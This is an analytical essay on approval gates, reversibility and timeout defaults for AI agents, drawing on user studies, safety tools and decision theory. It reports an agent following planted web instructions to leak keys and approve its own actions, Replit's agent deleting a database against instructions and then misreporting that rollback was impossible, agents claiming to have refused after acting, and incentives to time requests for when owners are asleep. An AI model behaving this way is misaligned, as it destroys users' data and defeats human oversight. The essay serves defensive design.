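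The monitor did much worse when part of the event record was missing, flagging only 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps. An "unknown" answer is useful here because it marks cases where the monitor lacks evidence. In the tests the system blocked these cases, which cut the completion of harmless tasks to 77% when the record was incomplete. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending them to a person instead, with the missing evidence stated. The person would then review only the cases the software can't settle.

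A confident but wrong statement on the approval screen would be worse than missing information, because a user who reads that a file contains only summary totals has little reason to open the log and check. Nobody in the experiment saw a false statement, so the experiment didn't measure how many people would have caught one.

### Why the catch rates differ so much

The three experiments with AI agents asked people to do rather different jobs.

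| Experiment | How common bad requests were | What made a request bad | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | A clearly dangerous command | 13.6% |
| Yan, approving every action | 7 of 18 | It went beyond the assigned task | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | It broke the user's instruction | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ledger | 6 of 12 | It broke the user's instruction | 75.8% |

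People who have already seen several bad requests in ten minutes have good reason to look for another. The coding testers saw only one, without warning, among otherwise routine prompts. None of the experiments varied how common bad requests were, so the size of this effect is unknown, but it probably explains much of the gap.

Each prompt also interrupted the testers' work on code. By contrast, Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, and the volunteers who tried the ledger were there as reviewers. An approval gate in daily use interrupts people much as these prompts interrupted the testers.

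The requests also differed in readability. A shell command can be hard to interpret even for programmers, whereas Yan's participants read descriptions such as "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip". These descriptions should have made overreach easier to spot, but the overreach was also more tempting, because many people would like travel insurance and few want an agent to run a destructive command. An approval may therefore reflect a failure to notice in one experiment and a change of mind in another.

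The owner of the storage volume has something in common with each group. Bad requests are rare for them and arrive during other work, as they did for the testers. But it's their own account, and if the standing rules are good, they might get one request a day rather than fifty. I expect them to do better than 14%, but not to reach 76% unless the request includes a good explanation. With a reviewer that weak, the protection a gate gives depends on what happens to unanswered requests.

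### What an approval request should show

Here are two versions of the request the owner might find at 10 a.m. Snapshots are saved copies of a volume.

```
SHORT
Allow the agent to delete volume 27?

FULLER
You asked:     "Clear out the waste."
Action:        Permanently delete volume 27 and its 3 snapshots
Effect:        No copy of these files will remain in this account
Evidence:      Not attached to a server. Last opened 11 months ago
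               by someone in the finance team. [Open log]
Not known:     Whether a copy exists anywhere else
If no answer:  The volume stays. This request expires at 18:00.
```

The fuller version follows the four principles behind the ledger. It repeats the user's instruction word for word, names the exact action, states its combined effect and links each claim to evidence the user can check. The owner can see at once that "clear out the waste" is a weak basis for destroying something the finance team has opened within the past year. With the short version, the owner has to remember the instruction and guess the rest. The last line makes clear whether silence counts as approval.

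The request includes snapshots because of the pilots. People check for the effects they expect, so a request should highlight any effects beyond the obvious meaning of the command. Olson also recommends that automation explain why it is acting as well as what it is doing. Following this advice is riskier with an agent, so the evidence line should come from the gate's own records, and any explanation from the agent should be clearly labelled as such.

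The request also has to be short. An owner shown forty lines of log may miss the one about the finance team, as some pilots missed an error on a page they had opened to look at. In Yan's experiment, the prompts described the data, recipient or amount in ordinary words and hid the tool's technical name behind a "more info" icon. This design is sensible, but participants still approved a good deal of overreach.

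A second approver helps less than expected if both people see the same screen. Olson cites research in which the second crew member in a cockpit caught relatively few errors because both pilots had a similar picture of the situation. For the storage volume, a colleague on the owner's team would be a weak second check. Someone in finance would be much better, and the owner can find whom to ask in the evidence line.

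A company can also use the tester study's method to measure how often its own approvers, using its own screens, catch dangerous requests. The gate would occasionally show a simulated dangerous request, which would do no harm if approved, and record the answer. This might also keep people a little more alert, since they would know that some requests are bad. The tests would have to be rare enough that people don't start treating every alarming request as a drill.

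## Which actions cannot be undone, and can a system tell?

If people miss many of the bad requests they see, it makes sense to save their attention for actions that nobody can reverse. The system then has to identify those actions, which it often can't do from the command alone. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then restored them. Text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a rich-text editor came back in none of them.

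Other everyday actions also depend on what else is in place:

| Action | How to undo it | How long that works | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a file | Restore a backup or take the file out of the trash | Until the backup expires or somebody empties the trash | Anyone who needs the file in the meantime |
| Change a database record | Write the old value back, if somebody saved it | Until somebody else changes the record | Anyone who acted on the new value |
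| Send an email | Cancel it while it is waiting to go out | Seconds or minutes, if the service delays sending at all | The recipient and anyone they tell |
| Pay a supplier | Cancel the payment or ask for a refund | Depends on the payment method and the supplier | The supplier, who may already have shipped the goods |
| Leak a password | Replace it, so that the old one stops working | Until somebody uses it | Everyone whose data it protects |

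Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for an exact undo: a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent can restore that state without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it. If the storage agent deletes volume 27 but keeps its snapshots, the deletion may meet all three. If the agent deletes the snapshots too, the deletion fails the first. If only the storage company's support staff can restore a deleted volume, the deletion fails the second.

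They sort actions into five classes, each with a suggested policy:

- **R0, no effect:** the agent acts.
- **R1, restorable:** the agent acts and then notifies the user.
- **R2, compensable:** a further action reaches an acceptable result at a known, limited cost, such as a cancellation fee. The agent asks, or spends from a budget the user approved in advance.
- **R3, hard to recover:** recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort. The agent asks every time.
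- **R4, irreversible:** the agent never acts without explicit authorisation. An action that the software doesn't recognise also goes here.

Whether an action requires approval should depend on its impact as well as its reversibility, since an agent that takes a shop's website offline for a day does real damage even if one command brings it back. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) therefore sorts actions by both.

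### Magentic-UI's Action Guard

Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, is an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its Action Guard checks every action in one or two stages before the agent takes it (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025).

In the first stage, the guard looks up the label that the developers gave to that type of action. They labelled uploading a file "always irreversible", so the guard prompts the user for approval. Scrolling is "never irreversible", so it goes ahead. Clicking a button is "maybe irreversible", because the same click can open a menu or place an order. In these cases, a second stage uses a language model to read the proposed action and the history of the task and decide whether a person has to approve.

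Besides reversibility, the judge's instructions cover whether an action could affect safety, privacy, data integrity or other people. If it could affect any of these, or if the judge is unsure, the user must approve it. Some of the examples of what does and doesn't need approval are hard to tell apart. One requires approval for code that creates files the user hasn't approved, but another exempts code that creates or opens files.

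Mozannar and colleagues tested the whole system against 24 adversarial scenarios, including fake browser updates and web pages with planted instructions. None succeeded with the default settings. However, the guard worked alongside sandboxes, user approval of new plans and a separate browser with no saved logins, so the result can't show how accurate the judge is. In one scenario the agent printed the machine's environment variables, settings that often include secret keys, but no key leaked because the sandbox didn't contain any.

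When the team switched off the safeguards, the agent followed planted instructions to send out private login keys, and to log in to its own web interface and approve its own actions. The self-approval is a good reason to deny the agent access to the approval controls.

Twelve people also tried the system for an hour each. Six saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, which is easy to reverse, while several wanted to approve payments. These comments suggest that the guard asks for approval too often, but nobody measured how often it fails to ask.

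### Disagreement over the labels

Later work suggests that the labelling itself is difficult. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a tool's developer attach hints such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi built a registry that sorts 536 MCP tools into their five classes, and compared it with the developers' hints for the 481 tools where they could. The two disagreed on 118 tools. For 61 of these, the disagreement would change whether the system asks a person. A system following the hints would run 20 of the 61 without asking and ask about the other 41, while one following the registry would do the opposite.

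The registry isn't a reliable answer key either. Waghmare and Sufi drafted it with help from AI, and when Sufi rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 ratings matched. Sufi chose a more severe class for 67 tools and a milder one for six. The sample included all 31 tools listed as restorable in the registry, but Sufi gave only two tools that rating. Some ratings differed because they rested on different assumptions, such as whether an outsider might see the change and who could reverse it. Developers who label actions "always", "maybe" or "never" have to make the same assumptions, and an action wrongly labelled "never" bypasses the judge.

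Sorting by reversibility also did not reduce the number of approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to records of earlier agent runs. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the rules would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that requires it before every change. In the 29 attacked runs where the harmful action could be identified, their rules paused it every time, while the simple rule paused it in 18. The 11 extra cases were all caught because their rules treat a web request as a possible leak once the agent has read data, since the requested address can include that data and send it out.

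*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) looks for a way to undo an action before the agent takes it. It searches a handwritten list of which tools reverse which, checks the candidates against the current state, and assembles a sequence of undo steps. It scores each step between 0 and 1, and the sequence takes the lowest of those scores. An exact reversal keeps the full weight assigned to it in the list. A partial remedy loses a fraction of its weight, so one with a weight of 1 and a loss of 0.3 scores 1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.7. POLAR would block an action that relied on that remedy, because the threshold is 0.8.

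In simulated customer service work with six models and three kinds of business, POLAR raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations. It helped four of the six models with airline bookings, but Qwen3.5-27B, one of the two strongest models, did worse in all three businesses. The score measures whether the agent completed its task, not how much harm POLAR prevented. The tested version also refuses an action instead of asking about it. Irreversibility is a better reason to ask than to refuse, because a customer may well want to cancel an order permanently.

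Relying on the agent to raise the problem is risky, because some agents do so too late. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that carry out an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. In a test from *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), the user's request matched more than one item. In 63% of the runs where Qwen3.5-27B went ahead with an irreversible cancellation, it mentioned the other match in its final message, too late for the user to act on it.

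### What 290 reports of damaged files show

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. "YOLO mode" means letting an agent run without approval prompts. Of these reports, 207 describe actual harm or a demonstrated attack, and the rest describe weaknesses that could lead to harm.

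Among reports with a clear outcome, 40% involved unrecoverable losses, 29% took considerable effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. People are more likely to write about a disaster than about a file they restored in a minute, so the 40% is a poor estimate of how often ordinary deletions are permanent. These cases still show that restoring from a backup often fails, because there was no backup or it didn't include the latest work.

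Jing's tests showed that a disguised command can get past a filter. The reports show that a command can also do something its author never intended. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the symbol also stands for that directory.

User review played a part in 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of them, the actions went through on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, for example by showing only the name of a script that could do anything. At least six cases fall into both groups. Most of these failures therefore happened without anyone looking at the action, and a better-worded prompt would have helped only in the 31 cases with uninformative prompts.

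### A filesystem that holds changes back

Zhong and colleagues argue that the filesystem, the part of the operating system that stores files, should keep track of what an agent does, because it handles the changes whichever command made them. When the agent edits or deletes a file, their filesystem, YoloFS, records the change in a separate store and leaves the original alone. The agent sees the changed version and can keep working, but it can't commit changes to the real files. At the end, the user reviews the combined changes and either commits or discards them.

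YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent a list of what changed, so the agent can roll back if something looks wrong. A snapshot can't undo reading a secret, so YoloFS stops the agent before it opens a sensitive file, asks the user, and denies access if no answer comes in time.

The team tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it detected and reversed the damage in eight tasks and accepted the changes as normal in the other three. In one of those three, a setup script overwrote the project's settings, which the agent considered "safe and expected". The user could still keep the original settings.

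On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. YoloFS also reduced the number of times the user had to step in from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Codex users also had to step in 0.4 times per task, because its sandbox lets it change project files without asking.

The projects in the damage test had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes a missing file easy to spot. No person reviewed the three cases that the agent accepted, so the test can't show whether a user would have caught them.

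### The Replit database

A person also has to know that an undo exists to use it. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, which runs events and an online community for software entrepreneurs. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission.

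After the deletion, the agent falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin wrote in an 18 July post, which LatestLY reproduces, that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, so accounts differ on the method. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* repeats the claim that no rollback was possible, but also reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups. Lemkin's post is the best evidence that the deletion was reversible.

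Lemkin could have found this out from Replit's documentation. The Stack quotes a passage from it saying that a rollback covers database changes and discards everything done after the chosen checkpoint. This made the agent's mistake more dangerous, because if Lemkin had believed the agent and spent a week rebuilding the database, a later rollback would have wiped out that work.

Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve its rollback and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation matters most, because it keeps the agent's mistakes from affecting live data without anyone having to answer an approval request.

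Here the agent wrongly claimed that a deletion was permanent. An agent that makes the opposite mistake, claiming that a permanent deletion can be undone, could get a person to approve it. An approval gate should therefore use information from the storage system to determine whether a deletion can be undone, and a company that depends on a backup should occasionally try restoring it.

### Making the action reversible instead of asking

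The storage agent's owner could avoid the 2 a.m. request by limiting what the agent can do. If its only "delete" command moves a volume to a trash folder that the agent can't empty, it can clear out everything that looks unused without asking first. Emptying the trash is the step that needs consent, and the company keeps paying for the volumes until somebody does it.

Other actions have similar substitutes. An email program can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, and an agent can save a draft for a person to send. Jules makes its changes in a copy of the code, and a database administrator can take a snapshot before an agent alters records.

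The undo period has to be longer than the time it takes someone to notice the mistake. Suppose the trash empties itself after 30 days. The finance team uses the volume once a year and last opened it 11 months ago, so they may look for it just after it has been permanently deleted. A 30-day trash folder would protect these records if the owner noticed the error the next morning, but might not if nobody noticed until the finance team needed them. The ten-minute delay on email has the same weakness overnight, because nobody is awake to cancel the message.

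The saved copy also has to exist before the action runs. Waghmare and Sufi treat a file edit as restorable only after the system confirms it has saved the earlier version. In their tests, when the save failed, the system went back to treating the edit as irreversible and held it.

Undoing an agent's action can destroy work that other people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a later edit by somebody else, and then restored the saved copy, which erased the later edit every time. A more careful method removed only the agent's change when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file alone for a person to sort out when they were on the same line. In a similar database test, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row that somebody had since added to it. The database then looked the same as it had before the agent started, so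 a check that compared only those two states would not have detected the loss.

Benchmarks also give agent developers little incentive to provide an undo. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that the benchmarks it covers don't score whether an agent left a way to roll back its action. A payment or a deletion counts as correct if it completes the task, even when nobody could trace and repair it afterwards.

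### Where an undo doesn't help

Disclosure is the clearest case of an action that cannot be undone. Of the harmful operations that Zhong and colleagues examined, 83% were overwrites or deletions, which a system can hold back for review. The other 17% were leaks of secrets. A company can replace a leaked password, but it can't make an outsider forget a customer's medical history. For information like this, the system has to stop the agent before it reads the data or sends anything out.

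Physical effects can also outlast the command that caused them. In HiveMQ's alarm-threshold example, an operator can restore the old value in seconds. But if a tank overheats while the threshold is too high, restoring the value doesn't repair the tank. Whether the action is reversible depends on what happens in the plant before someone changes the threshold back.

An action can also be hard to undo because other people have relied on it. If an agent cancels a flight by mistake, the airline may refund the fare but have already sold the seat to someone else. If it tells forty guests that an event is off, a correction an hour later won't reach everyone before they make other plans. The user can apologise and pay compensation, but the people affected never agreed to bear the risk of the agent's mistakes.

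Staging also covers only the system that provides it. YoloFS holds back changes to files on the user's own machine, but it cannot stop the storage agent's command to delete a volume, which goes over the network to a cloud service. Unless that service has its own trash folder or protected snapshots, the owner still needs an approval gate.

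## What a timeout should do when the action is irreversible

Suppose the request to delete volume 27 expires at 3 a.m., while the owner is asleep. The storage service has no trash folder, so the deletion would be permanent. Keeping the volume by default could waste some storage fees, while deleting it by default could destroy the finance team's records.

### The break-even probability

Three quantities determine which mistake is worse on average. Let p be the probability, given that nobody has answered, that the owner wants the deletion. D is the cost of waiting if they do want it, and H is the harm of deleting if they don't. Waiting then loses pD on average, and deleting loses (1 − p)H. Going ahead pays only if waiting would lose more:

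```
pD > (1 − p)H
which is the same as
p > H / (H + D)
```

For the storage volume, if D is $50, a generous estimate for a few hours' rent, and H is $100,000 for the lost records, the threshold is 100,000 / 100,050, or 99.95%. Deleting without an answer then costs more on average than waiting if more than about one in 2,000 of the unanswered deletions is unwanted. If the deletion only moves the volume to a recoverable trash folder, a mistake might cost $200 of somebody's time, and the threshold falls to 80%.

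Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient who might have a disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic version as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. With D in place of B, this is H / (H + D).

Showing that a system meets a 99.95% threshold is also very hard. To be 95% confident that it does, a company would have to check about 6,000 unanswered deletion requests and find that the owner had wanted every deletion. For the 80% threshold, 14 requests would be enough.

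The formula compares acting with waiting, but the system can also ask. In the late 1990s, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* worked out when asking is best for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read email and offered to put meetings in the user's calendar. The program does nothing below a lower threshold, acts above an upper one, and asks in between. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* gives doctors a similar rule, that a diagnostic test is worth doing only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds.

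If a question takes $2 of the owner's time and they would answer it correctly, asking before a permanent deletion is better than either deleting without asking or not deleting when p is between 4% and 99.998%. If nobody answers, the break-even rule applies again, and the system should delete only if p is above 99.95%. A veto window, which means asking first and acting if nobody answers, therefore makes sense only when p is between 99.95% and 99.998%. For a deletion to the trash folder, that range is 80% to 99%, so a veto window suits many recoverable deletions but almost no permanent ones.

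LookOut didn't act when the user ignored its question. It waited for a while, longer if it estimated that the user probably wanted help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

### Why an approval rate can't stand in for p

If p is Claude Code's 97% approval rate, it is well below the 99.95% threshold, and deleting on silence would lose $3,000 on average, against $48.50 for waiting. With the trash folder, 97% is well above the lower threshold, so it matters whether the approval rate actually measures p.

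The approval rate covers only requests that users answered, many of them reflexively if Anthropic is right. Most of those requests were for routine commands, so the rate for deleting storage volumes could be much lower. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns against treating repeated clicks on "allow" as evidence that a user wants the system to make the same decision in future. Those clicks are even weaker evidence that the user would approve a request they never answered.

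An unanswered request can even make it less likely that the owner wants the action. By Bayes' rule, the odds that they want it have to be multiplied by the ratio of two probabilities: how often people stay silent about actions they want, and how often they stay silent about actions they don't want. Here are four invented cases, each starting from 97%:

| Why nobody has objected or approved | Silent if the action is wanted | Silent if it is unwanted | p after silence |
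|---|---|---|---|
| The owner is asleep or the message was lost | 50% | 50% | 97% |
| Doubtful requests make the owner stop and check | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| The owner reads veto notices and objects to most bad ones | 100% | 10% | 99.7% |
| The owner reads veto notices but objects to only 13.6% of bad ones | 100% | 86.4% | 97.4% |

Sleep, a lost notification and an outage all belong in the first row, because each is just as likely whether or not the owner wants the action. The third row is the best case for a veto window, since an attentive owner who reads the notice and lets it pass has given some evidence that they don't object. But even this case doesn't reach 99.95%, and the software usually can't determine which row applies. A delivery receipt shows that the message reached a phone, but not that the owner read it.

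People can also decide in advance what silence will mean. If the owner writes on Monday, "Delete volume 27 on Friday unless you hear from me," they have approved one named deletion and kept the right to cancel it. If the system instead sends a message at 2 a.m. and gets no reply, it has no such approval.

### What waiting buys

So far the break-even rule has included only the disadvantages of waiting, but waiting also has value when somebody may learn more in the meantime. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, independently worked out that value for another irreversible decision, whether to build on wild land. A planner who preserves the land this year can still build on it next year, when biologists may know more about the species that live there. Building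 this year removes that choice. Preservation therefore has an extra benefit, called quasi-option value, which a planner misses by comparing only today's average estimates.

For example, suppose deleting the volume would save $600 in rent if it is rubbish, waiting until morning would reduce that saving by $50, and there is a 99.9% chance that it is rubbish.

| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Never delete | $0 |
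| Delete at 3 a.m. | $499 |
| Wait, learn nothing, delete at 10 a.m. | $449 |
| Wait, find out whether the owner wants it deleted, then decide | $549 |

Waiting for an answer is better than deleting the volume at 3 a.m. Waiting costs about $50 and avoids a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $100,000, so its option value is $100 on average. Deleting looks like a good decision if the only alternative is to keep the volume for ever.

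Option value can be large enough to matter even when the evidence favours the irreversible choice. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) works through a partly hypothetical example about a wild, perennial relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. It assumes that the expected future benefits are $3.111 billion from developing the land and $0.763 billion from preserving it. Because research might show that the plant is valuable, the option value is still $0.328 billion. The land should stay undeveloped unless the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

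Option value supports treating silence as "not yet" rather than "never". *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling companies' AI agents, requires approval for actions such as permanently blocking a bank account. If the approval times out, the system either terminates or holds the action, depending on how the company configures it. Neither setting blocks the account. But if termination also stops the agent from asking again, it rules out good actions as well as bad ones. With a hold, or an expired request that the agent can renew later, the company can still decide whether to block the account.

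### When there is nothing to gain by waiting

Arrow and Fisher acknowledged that irreversibility only reduces the benefits of an action, which may still outweigh its costs. Their argument also depends on several conditions that a storage system may not meet.

Most importantly, waiting has to bring information. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. In the table above, waiting and learning nothing is $50 worse than deleting straight away. This could happen if the volume's owner left the company years ago and nobody else knows what is on it. Blocking the deletion every night would then only add rent, unless somebody tries to find out. A timeout should therefore send the question to someone who can answer it, rather than just repeat it to an abandoned inbox.

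Sometimes acting is the only way to get the information needed for a decision. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) gives the example of oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to sell. The paper agrees with critics that this strengthens the case for some development. How much development is justified depends on how small a step would reveal the answer. For the storage volume, a small step would be to make it inaccessible for a month, without deleting it, and see whether anybody complains. A month may be too short for records that the finance team opens once a year, but the test itself does no permanent damage.

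Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD chapter's example is climate change, where money spent on prevention may be unrecoverable, but the warming during a delay is irreversible too. An agent trying to stop a database from filling up faces the same problem, so the choice of a safe state has to account for the harm that waiting can do.

Economists have debated whether Arrow and Fisher's result also holds for decisions that are a matter of degree, such as how much of a forest to clear. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than previously recognised, but fails for a decision-maker who strongly prefers steady benefits over time. Deleting one volume is all or nothing, which is the simple case the result covers.

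### What an answer is worth

Waiting for a person's answer is valuable only if the answer is informative. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes this precise with a simple model. A robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce what it wants to do and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The person knows the action's value to them, U, but the robot knows only the probability of each possible value.

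A person who never makes mistakes allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Asking is then worth E[max(U, 0)], where E is the average over the robot's probability distribution for U. Without the person, the robot must make the same choice whatever U is, so the best it can get on average is max(E[U], 0). Asking is never worth less than that, and it is worth strictly more whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

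Take an action that is worth +10 with a probability of 90% and −1,000 with a probability of 10%:

| Who decides | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the action always runs | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 | −91 |
| Nobody; the action never runs | 0 | 0 |
| A perfect reviewer | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| A reviewer who approves every good action but catches only 13.6% of bad ones | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.864 × 1,000 | −77.4 |

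The last reviewer has the same catch rate as Anthropic's paid testers. Asking this reviewer is far worse than never acting. At these stakes, a reviewer who approves every good action must catch at least 91% of the bad ones for asking to be better than never acting. The figures are invented, though, and milder stakes change the result. If a bad action is worth −50, always acting yields 4, and asking the careless reviewer yields about 4.7.

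Suppose the careless reviewer answers only half the requests, regardless of whether they are good. The average for the original example is −38.7 if silence counts as refusal and −84.2 if it counts as approval. Refusal is clearly the better default, but it stops only the unanswered half, and the answered requests lose as much as before. A company that adopts a strict timeout therefore still has to reduce careless approval by asking fewer questions and showing people better evidence.

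The model also explains why a sleeping owner's silence gives the agent so little information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a person who presses the switch for a reason with lightning that hits it at random. If the response has nothing to do with U, waiting for it is never better than the best choice the robot could have made alone. Silence from a sleeping owner also has nothing to do with U, so when the deadline passes, the agent knows no more about what the owner wants than it did when it sent the request.

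In the original game, the robot itself decides whether to ask, and with a careless person it may prefer not to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. When the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve, its incentive to ask is:

```
σ² × R − |μ| × C
```

Here σ² measures the robot's uncertainty, R measures how closely the person's approvals follow the action's real value, |μ| is the size of the robot's average estimate of U, and C is the chance that the person overrules the choice this estimate favours. If the robot is very certain, or thinks its reviewer is unreliable, the result is negative and the robot bypasses the person. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that, with an imperfectly rational person, a robot will leave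 its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

This is another reason not to let the model decide when an approval gate asks for consent. An agent may correctly conclude that its owner approves every request without reading it, yet still misjudge how many requests to send.

### If silence gives permission

If silence authorises an action, the system has more authority when its owner is unavailable. Suppose the owner answers 90% of requests during the day and 5% at night, and would refuse a particular deletion every time they saw it. A default of refusal would always block the deletion, while a default of going ahead would let it run 10% of the time when proposed during the day and 95% of the time at night.

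If a timeout counts as approval, an agent can exploit it without planning to. If its developers tune it to complete more tasks, and requests sent at night succeed more often, the tuning may favour sending them at night. It may also favour long batches that nobody finishes reading, or vague messages that don't seem urgent. An attacker who has already manipulated the agent would only have to keep the owner from seeing the request, for example by flooding their phone with other notifications. An ordinary outage of the message service would also let through every request in the queue.

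None of the earlier incidents involved an agent that timed its requests this way, so this remains an argument about incentives. It also doesn't apply to the robot in the off-switch game, which values only what the person values and has nothing to gain from their absence. But companies can't assume that their agents have that goal.

Counting silence as refusal gives developers a better reason to tune the agent's requests, since a request can succeed only if someone reads and understands it. But the agent may also pester the owner, which Zhang's budget penalty is meant to discourage, or look for another way to get the same result. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents do the latter by design after a denial, and that it can feel like overreach when the user objected to the purpose and not just to the specific permission. If the request to delete volume 27 has expired, nobody has said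 whether the objection would be to the purpose or only to the permission. The block should therefore cover every route to the same loss, such as overwriting the volume or closing the account that pays for it.

### The replies from those who would act

People who favour acting on silence can accept this arithmetic but dispute the numbers used in it. One objection is that a $50 loss from delay is small only if it happens once. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, argues that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck when an agent's sessions run for hours or many run in parallel. Anthropic reports that Nuro, one of its customers, runs research agents overnight and has finished code ready for review by morning. If such an agent stops at 1 a.m. because a request goes unanswered, the company loses the rest of the night's work.

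A large number of requests doesn't change the threshold by itself, because the losses from waiting and from acting grow together. In 1,000 requests with one bad deletion, waiting every time costs $49,950, less than the $100,000 that acting would cost. In 5,000 requests with one bad deletion, waiting costs $249,950, so acting is cheaper. The break-even point is still one bad deletion in 2,000 requests.

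The objection is stronger when delays compound. Suppose 20 held steps cost $50 each and together make a team miss a deadline worth $20,000. The average cost per step is then $1,050. That lowers the threshold for the permanent deletion only to 99%, but it lowers the threshold for the version with a trash folder from 80% to 16%, which makes holding the action hard to defend. A company should therefore estimate D for the whole job rather than for each request.

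A second objection is that H should be the average harm across all unwanted deletions, and $100,000 is the harm from the worst one. If one in 100 unwanted deletions destroys records worth $100,000 and the rest cost $200 each, the average is $1,198. The threshold falls to about 96%, so a true p of 97% would be enough to act on.

That criticism is fair if someone puts the worst case into the formula, but the estimate now depends on a second rare event, which is as hard to measure as the first. A company may also consider one ruinous loss worse than the same amount spread over many delays. Djulbegovic and colleagues let patients give harm extra weight in this way, and doubling its weight here raises the threshold to 98%. The harm may also fall on someone other than the agent's owner, who saves the rent while the finance team loses its records without having had a chance to object.

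The third objection, already raised in discussing automated reviewers, is that users whose agents stall may remove the gate altogether. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. If a strict timeout pushes a user into doing this, the agent will act without notice, whereas an agent that acts on silence at least asks first. This is a good reason to reserve refusal on silence for a short list of permanent, high-stakes actions, but a much weaker reason to let those actions run unanswered, because a short list rarely interrupts anyone.

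Designers can often also change what the agent does at the deadline. For volume 27, it could copy the contents to cheap archive storage, check that the copy opens, and then delete the expensive original. That saves most of the storage bill, and a mistake wastes only the time it takes to restore the copy, so the lower threshold of about 80% applies. The owner would still have to approve deleting the archived copy, but that request can stay open indefinitely.

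## When doing nothing is harmful: choosing the safe state

A request to delete an archived copy can stay open indefinitely because nothing happens to the copy in the meantime. But suppose a live database has 40 gigabytes free at 2 a.m., uses another 10 every hour, and stops accepting customers' orders when it is full. The storage agent asks to enlarge the disk, but the owner is asleep until 10. If the gate blocks the enlargement and the system does nothing else, the database stops accepting orders at 6 a.m. and the company loses four hours of orders.

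The gate worked as designed, since no unapproved action ran, but the result wasn't safe. Doing nothing is safe only when the situation stays the same during the wait. It can be dangerous when conditions keep changing, as they do around a car on a motorway or an armed drone that has lost its radio link. It can also be dangerous when a task is half done, because stopping partway may be worse than finishing or never starting.

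### Choosing a fallback for the database

The builder has to choose a fallback before the agent starts work, because at 2 a.m. there is nobody to consult. The choice takes four steps:

1. List what continues during the wait. Here, customers keep ordering, which uses 2 gigabytes an hour, and a nightly import of sales statistics uses the other 8.
2. Compare the harm of waiting with the harm of each fallback.
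3. Prefer a fallback that somebody can undo.
4. Get the owner's consent to that fallback in advance.

| What the system could do | Harm by 10 a.m. | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Four hours without orders | Nobody can bring back the lost orders |
| Delete old log files | None, unless someone needs them | Restore a backup, if there is one |
| Enlarge the disk | A higher monthly bill | Often hard, since many services can enlarge a disk but not shrink it |
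| Pause the import | Statistics arrive late | Restart the import |

Pausing the import is the best of these options, but only if it happens early enough. At 5 a.m. the disk would have 10 gigabytes left, which orders alone would fill at exactly 10 a.m. At 4 a.m. it would have 20 gigabytes left, enough to last until 2 p.m. The builder should therefore set the deadline by finding the last moment at which the fallback still works and subtracting a margin.

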